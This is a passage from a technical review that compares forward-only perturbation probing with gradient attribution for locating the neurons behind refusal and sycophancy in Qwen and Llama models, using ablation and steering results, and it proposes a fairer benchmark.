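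Ablation may have removed some of the corrections only from the opening words of the reply. When asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, the ablated model began "Yes, that is correct", then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. The neurons were chosen for their effect on whether the reply begins with "Yes" or "No", and in this example they mostly controlled that choice.

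Amplifying the neurons had the opposite effect. Doubling the activations of ten neurons raised the correction rate on the 200 questions from 52 to 88 per cent in Qwen3.5-2B, and from 49 to 63 per cent in the larger Qwen3-4B. Multiplying them by five made the text less coherent. The behaviour seems to depend on more neurons in Qwen3-4B, since ablating 50 only reduced the rate of giving in from 60 to 16.7 per cent.

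Two of the neurons in the smaller model appeared to work together. Across 16 prompts, ablating the first neuron changed one response and ablating the second changed two, but ablating both changed five. Liu and colleagues call the circuit cooperative, which would be a problem for a score that treats neurons separately. However, counting changed responses can give this result even when the effects on the metric add up. If a prompt's metric is 1.0 and each ablation lowers it by 0.6, neither ablation alone makes it negative, but the two together lower it to −0.2 and change the answer.

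## Gradient and forward-only rankings tested on the same models

Liu and colleagues reported a comparison of perturbation probing with gradient rankings for refusal but not for sycophancy, so a gradient might have picked out the same neurons in their sycophancy experiments. For refusal, they ranked the neurons in six models by perturbation probing and by three gradient scores, ablated the top 10 or top 50 in each ranking, and measured the change in a behaviour metric.

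The metric is the average logit of a few words that typically open a refusal minus the average logit of a few words that typically open an ordinary answer. A large fall after ablation means the ablated neurons supported refusal at the first token of the reply. The metric does not measure what the model writes after that token.

### Six models and four rankings

The table gives the percentage change in the metric for perturbation probing and the two better gradient scores.

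| Model | Gradient × activation, top 10 | Integrated gradients, top 10 | Perturbation probing, top 10 | Gradient × activation, top 50 | Integrated gradients, top 50 | Perturbation probing, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +13.4 | −2.1 | +4.5 | −29.6 | −29.8 | −29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −37.4 | −40.7 | −56.2 | −45.1 | −37.5 | −61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −27.6 | −31.5 | −26.4 | −46.7 | −63.0 | −56.9 |
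| Qwen2.5-14B | −37.8 | −48.5 | −50.7 | −54.6 | −64.1 | −58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +15.1 | +4.5 | +3.6 | −40.3 | −49.4 | −33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.2 | −22.2 | −10.7 | −41.5 | −43.4 | −30.2 |
| Average | −16.6 | −23.4 | −22.7 | −43.0 | −47.9 | −44.9 |

With 10 neurons, perturbation probing did best on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the metric by 56.2 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for integrated gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the metric by only 10.7 per cent, compared with 25.2 per cent for gradient times activation. With 50 neurons, integrated gradients lowered the metric most on four of the six models, and perturbation probing did so on one. On the smallest model, all the methods were within 2.4 points of each other.

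The third gradient score, the plain gradient, was the weakest. Ablating the neurons it chose lowered the metric by an average of 5 per cent with 10 neurons and 37 per cent with 50. On Llama-3.2-3B with 10 neurons, however, it was the only method whose neurons lowered the metric when ablated, by 18.7 per cent. The neurons chosen by every other method raised it.

Comparing the best of three gradient scores with a single forward-only score favours the gradient methods, so it is fairer to compare integrated gradients alone. With 10 neurons, integrated gradients outperform perturbation probing on three of the six models. With 50, they do so on five, although on one of those the difference is only 0.6 points. On average, the two methods are nearly level with 10 neurons, and integrated gradients are 3 points ahead with 50.

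Differences of a few points mean little, because Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison and do not say which prompts they used. Elsewhere they report four figures for ablating the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, which range from 49 to 64 per cent depending on the prompts and the exact form of the metric, a spread of 15 points. Perturbation probing and integrated gradients differ by more than that in only three of the table's twelve comparisons. Changing the prompts would probably move both methods' figures in the same direction, so the differences between the methods may be more stable than the figures, but nobody has checked.

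Perturbation probing's best result did not hold up on new prompts. When Liu and colleagues tested their top 10 neurons in Qwen3-4B on 200 new prompts, the metric fell by 1.8 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent in the table, and they don't explain the difference. The result for 50 neurons held up much better, at 56.6 per cent on the new prompts and 61.2 per cent in the table. Liu and colleagues did not run the gradient rankings on the new prompts, so it is unclear whether the gradients' top 10 would have done any better.

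### What the six-model test leaves out

A ranking can correctly identify the most influential neurons and still do badly in this test. Neurons with large but opposite effects belong near the top, but their effects cancel when a researcher ablates them together. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the ten neurons with the largest plain gradients raised the metric by 31.6 per cent, which probably means most of them reduced refusal.

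Liu and colleagues argue that their score avoids this problem because it separates neurons that support a behaviour from those that oppose it. But their ranking includes neurons with large scores of either sign, and ablating their top ten in the same model also raised the metric, though by only 4.5 per cent. The sign of gradient times activation predicts whether ablating a neuron will lower or raise the metric. To get the largest fall, a researcher could therefore discard the neurons whose sign predicts a rise before choosing the top ten, and could do something similar with perturbation probing.

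A more important omission is attribution patching. Perturbation probing differs from gradient times activation in both of the factors that make up the score:

| | Direct effect, c | Full gradient, g |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on one prompt, h | h × c, absent from the comparison | Gradient × activation |
| Difference between prompts, Δa | Perturbation probing | Attribution patching, absent from the comparison |

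The comparison covers only two opposite corners of this table. If perturbation probing does better, the reason could be that it contrasts prompts, as attribution patching also does, and if it does worse, the reason could be that it omits indirect effects. Adding attribution patching would separate these explanations. The comparison also leaves out RelP, which outperformed integrated gradients in Arora and colleagues' neuron experiments.

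The results also cover only refusal. A gradient ranking for behaviours such as arithmetic and language would have directly tested Liu and colleagues' conclusion that attention largely carries them. If neurons chosen by gradient had changed the model's arithmetic, the forward-only ranking would have been at fault. Arora and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both used gradient-based scores to find small sets of neurons that matter for grammar, but in other models.

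### None of four against four of four

A comparison in Liu's *Leverage Is Not Reach* is much less favourable to gradients. It also tests refusal, but uses steering instead of ablation, on Qwen2.5-3B. Liu took the top 20 neurons by gradient and the top 19 from an alternative method, steered each separately on 24 prompts, and checked whether the behaviour changed while the text stayed coherent.

| | Gradient, top 20 | Alternative, top 19 |
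|---|---|---|
| Known controllers included | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Neuron–prompt pairs where steering worked | 18 of 480 (3.8%) | 54 of 456 (11.8%) |
| Best single neuron | 6 of 24 prompts | 20 of 24 prompts |
| Neurons classed as inert | 15 | 0 |

The preprint describes the alternative method in two ways. The abstract presents it as a forward-only contrastive screen, which ranks neurons by Δa, combined with the rule that a controller's trigger must lie below its ceiling. The section that reports the results instead calls the method a "causal filter" and bases it on a classification of neurons by slope and curvature. This filter removes neurons whose write directions are long relative to the residual stream, because steering them makes text collapse at a lower dose.

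These are different procedures, and measuring curvature takes extra passes for each neuron. Liu says both sides of the comparison used equal compute but doesn't give the number of passes. The description also doesn't specify which neurons entered the filter, what thresholds it used or how it ordered the neurons that passed. The result therefore doesn't show that a ranking by activation differences alone would recover all four controllers.

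The result in the last row of the table may follow from the method's design. Liu's classification includes classes of inert neurons. If the filter discards those classes, its list cannot contain inert neurons, however well or badly the filter works.

The four known controllers were also a biased test, because they were almost certainly found with a forward-only method. Liu found all but the previously published controllers by comparing activations, and names no published one in Qwen2.5-3B. Suppose a model has 40 controllers and a forward-only search has found four of them. A gradient ranking could place ten of the other controllers at the top and still score zero out of four.

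Two of Liu's harmless examples raise a similar concern. Liu says that perturbation probing surfaced the language neuron "as a low-gradient neuron", and that the arithmetic neuron was found after gradient attribution had missed it. These examples illustrate what a gradient can miss, but they can't show how often this happens.

The absence of all four neurons from the gradient top 20 is also weak evidence for Liu's claim that gradients "anti-predict control". The model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a random list of 20 would almost certainly miss them too. To support the claim, Liu would have to show that the four rank below most other neurons. The comparison shows only that they are outside the top 20, and they could still rank 21st to 24th.

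The steering results are more convincing because they do not depend on which controllers were already known. Steering worked about three times as often with the filter's neurons as with the gradient's. One neuron accounts for 20 of the filter's 54 successes, but with the best neuron removed from each list, the success rate is still 7.9 per cent for the filter and 2.6 per cent for the gradient. Some of this advantage may come from the filter removing neurons that make the text collapse. Liu could have removed such neurons from the gradient's list too before comparing the two.

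Liu's conclusion does not extend to integrated gradients, which did much better than the plain gradient in the six-model comparison. That comparison shows that one gradient score can succeed where another fails, but because it used ablation, it does not show that integrated gradients would find neurons that steer well.

### High recall and low precision

Liu tested the ranking by activation differences more directly on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring its recall (the share of known controllers that appear near the top of the ranking) and precision (the share of neurons near the top that are controllers).

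The ranking covered 301,056 neurons in 21 of the model's 32 layers. All six known refusal controllers were in the top 50, or the top 0.017 per cent.

However, Liu had found five of the six neurons with the same kind of ranking, so their high positions are close to guaranteed. The only independent test is the sixth neuron, which another group had already published. A random neuron would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of ranking in the top 50, so the sixth neuron's position there is unlikely to be luck, but this is evidence from only one neuron.

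Precision was much lower. The neuron with the largest activation difference was not a controller. Liu examined 18 further candidates from near the top of the ranking and rejected 13 because steering them made the text collapse or worked only in the wrong direction. The other five failed a stricter check on the text's content. Including the six known controllers, 6 of 24 candidates (25 per cent) passed.

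That figure depends on applying different standards to the two groups. Only three of the six known controllers met the stricter standard that eliminated the last five candidates. Applying it to all 24 neurons would reduce precision to 3 in 24, or 12.5 per cent. Dropping it for all 24 could raise precision to as much as 11 in 24, or 46 per cent, depending on how many of the last five met the looser standard.

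Even 12.5 per cent, or one controller for every eight neurons steered, would be a good result for a quick search if controllers are as rare as Liu's other experiments suggest. But Liu does not report a gradient ranking for the same 301,056 neurons, so the experiment shows that activation differences are useful for finding candidates, but not that they are better than gradients. A comparison would have been especially interesting because a gradient score did best on both Llama models in the six-model test.

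Herring and colleagues, who also rank neurons by Δa alone, compared ablating their chosen neurons with steering a whole layer's residual stream. Both methods start from activation differences, so the comparison tests the intervention more than the ranking. Faithfulness, as Arora and colleagues calculate it, requires only a metric and a set of neurons to keep, regardless of how the set was chosen. It could therefore compare Herring and colleagues' neurons with an equal number chosen by gradient, although they say that the usual faithfulness measures do not apply directly to their method because it uses raw differences instead of attribution scores.

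### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Activation differences can generally be expected to have low precision because they measure what a neuron detects, while the gradient measures how the output would respond to a change in the neuron's activation.

Researchers have studied this distinction mostly in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a larger number of units called features, few of which are active at once. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. The earlier paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025), concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for steering a model's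 output if the right features are selected.

Mueller and colleagues tested how selective such features are when researchers choose them by correlation. They generated sentences with labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they found the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with the label. They used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with several kinds of autoencoder.

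Correlation is closely related to the activation difference. If half of the sentences have positive sentiment and half do not, then

correlation = Δa / 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation over all the sentences. A feature with average activations of 3 and 1 in the two halves and a standard deviation of 2 therefore has a correlation of 0.5. Dividing by σ means that multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant does not change its rank, which avoids one weakness of ranking by Δa alone. It does nothing to distinguish detecting from controlling.

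Judged by correlation, the features looked well separated, and most responded to only one concept. Mueller and colleagues then steered each chosen feature and measured the result with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concepts from the activations in the model's final layer. Steering usually moved the target concept in the intended direction, but it moved other concepts as well. They define

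selectivity = effect on the target / sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training sentences. For a positive-sentiment feature, the denominator includes eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.5 means that each of the eight moves a quarter as much as the target, on average.

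Most of the chosen features moved their targets, so these results do not show that detectors lack control. They show that a feature can respond to a single concept and still change several when a researcher steers it. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features.

Given the earlier finding about detecting and controlling, Mueller and colleagues also tested features chosen by gradient attribution, which they report in an appendix. Their main conclusions concern features chosen by correlation. Such comparisons depend heavily on which quantity is differentiated. If a researcher takes the gradient of a probe's output and then scores the steering with the same probe, the gradient will favour features that move the probe, including any that exploit its mistakes. The resulting advantage may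 not carry over to the generated text.

It is uncertain how far this applies to neurons. If the neurons that detect features of the input were almost entirely separate from those that control behaviour, activation differences should rarely find a controlling neuron, yet the one published neuron in Liu's test ranked in the top 50. A refusal neuron may both respond to the request and influence the reply, whereas a neuron for Chinese characters might respond to them without influencing the reply.

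### Why the results differ

The gradient scores that did poorly were mostly the simplest, such as the plain next-token gradient Liu used. In the six-model comparison, integrated gradients did about as well as perturbation probing with 10 neurons and somewhat better with 50.

The advantage of integrated gradients when 50 neurons are ablated may come from redundant neurons, to which the method can assign a nonzero score even where a single gradient is zero. Ablating a larger group is more likely to remove redundant neurons together and reveal their joint effect. This explanation would fit the figures, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

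They explain the split by model family instead, saying that perturbation probing is better on Qwen and gradients are better on Llama. Only the Llama result is consistent. With 50 neurons, integrated gradients lowered the metric by an average of 46 per cent on the two Llama models, compared with 32 per cent for perturbation probing. On the four Qwen models, the averages were 49 per cent for integrated gradients and 51 per cent for perturbation probing, which was ahead only because of Qwen3-4B. On the other three, integrated gradients were ahead by about 4 points.

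Liu and colleagues looked for a model property that would predict which method wins. They calculated the ratio of the last layer's contribution to the metric to the contribution already in the residual stream. Across 13 models, this ratio predicted fairly well how much ablation would lower the refusal metric (R² = 0.81), but not which method gave the better ranking. Llama-3.2-3B has a higher ratio than Qwen3-4B, yet gradients did better on Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest ratio of the six models, and integrated gradients won there with both 10 and 50 neurons.

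A more likely explanation is that neurons in the Llama models act more through later layers, and perturbation probing ignores these indirect effects. Liu and colleagues report two measurements that suggest this, although they do not use them to explain the comparison. In Qwen3-4B, the summed direct effects of their top 50 neurons predicted the effect of ablating those neurons to within 4 per cent. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the top 50 had 11 per cent more effect than predicted, and ablating the top 1,000 had 37 per cent more.

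They also ablated neurons in pairs. Suppose an early neuron adds 1.0 to the metric directly and another 0.5 by activating a later neuron, whose total contribution is 1.0. Ablating the early neuron lowers the metric by 1.5 and ablating the later one lowers it by 1.0, but ablating both lowers it by only 2.0. The separate effects add up to 2.5, which overstates the joint effect by 25 per cent. A score based on direct effects would give the early neuron 1.0 instead of 1.5.

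In Llama-3.1-8B, the average discrepancy for pairs in different layers was 26 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Single neurons have smaller effects in the Llama model, which makes this percentage noisier, but the discrepancy for pairs in the same layer was only 6 per cent, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger discrepancy between layers to paths through attention, which a full gradient includes.

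The type of intervention probably matters as well. The six-model comparison used ablation, whose effect gradient times activation is designed to estimate. Liu used steering, where a neuron can have a threshold that doesn't show up in any local gradient. Gradients could be better for ablation and activation differences better for steering, even in the same model. This is a guess, because no experiment described here varied the intervention while keeping the model and the rankings fixed.

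### A test that would be fair to both

A fair comparison needs a list of controllers found without using either ranking. Steering random neurons could produce one in principle, but controllers may be too rare to find this way. If a researcher steers 1,000 random neurons in Qwen3-4B and finds no controllers, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 1,050 of the model's 350,208 neurons.

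Pooling the rankings would be more efficient. The researcher would take the top 200 neurons from each of six rankings, mix them with random neurons from the same layers, and test them all without knowing which ranking each came from. The six rankings could be the four combinations in the small table above, integrated gradients, and Δa alone. The pool would contain at most 1,200 ranked neurons plus the random ones, and Liu has already steered 1,200 neurons in a single search.

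The pool would also show how many of each method's controllers the other method finds. Suppose the gradient's list contains 12 controllers and the forward-only list contains 10, with 4 in common. The gradient then found 4 of the forward-only ranking's 10, and the forward-only ranking 4 of the gradient's 12. Liu's result of none against four gives only one of these two comparisons. If the lists were independent, there would be about 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 controllers in total, so each method would have missed most of them. The true total is probably higher, since both lists may favour the same easily found neurons.

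The researcher would need to ablate, patch and steer each neuron in the pool, and report the results of each method separately. When steering, the researcher should set every push to the same fraction of the residual stream's norm, so that neurons with long write vectors have no advantage or disadvantage, and should try both directions. The researcher would also need to test the top 10 and top 50 neurons in each ranking as groups, after removing neurons whose scores have the wrong sign.

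Language choice, arithmetic and subject-verb agreement would suit the test better than refusal, because a program can check whether the answer is in Chinese, gives the correct product or uses the right verb. These checks apply to the finished text and do not favour any ranking method, whereas a logit metric may favour the method that used it to choose neurons. For arithmetic, the gradient's metric should also cover the token where the answer appears, not just the first token of the reply. The test should use different prompts from those used to rank the neurons, because the result for the top 10 in Qwen3-4B changed so much on new prompts.

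At least two models from each of several families would be necessary to tell a difference between families from a peculiarity of one model.
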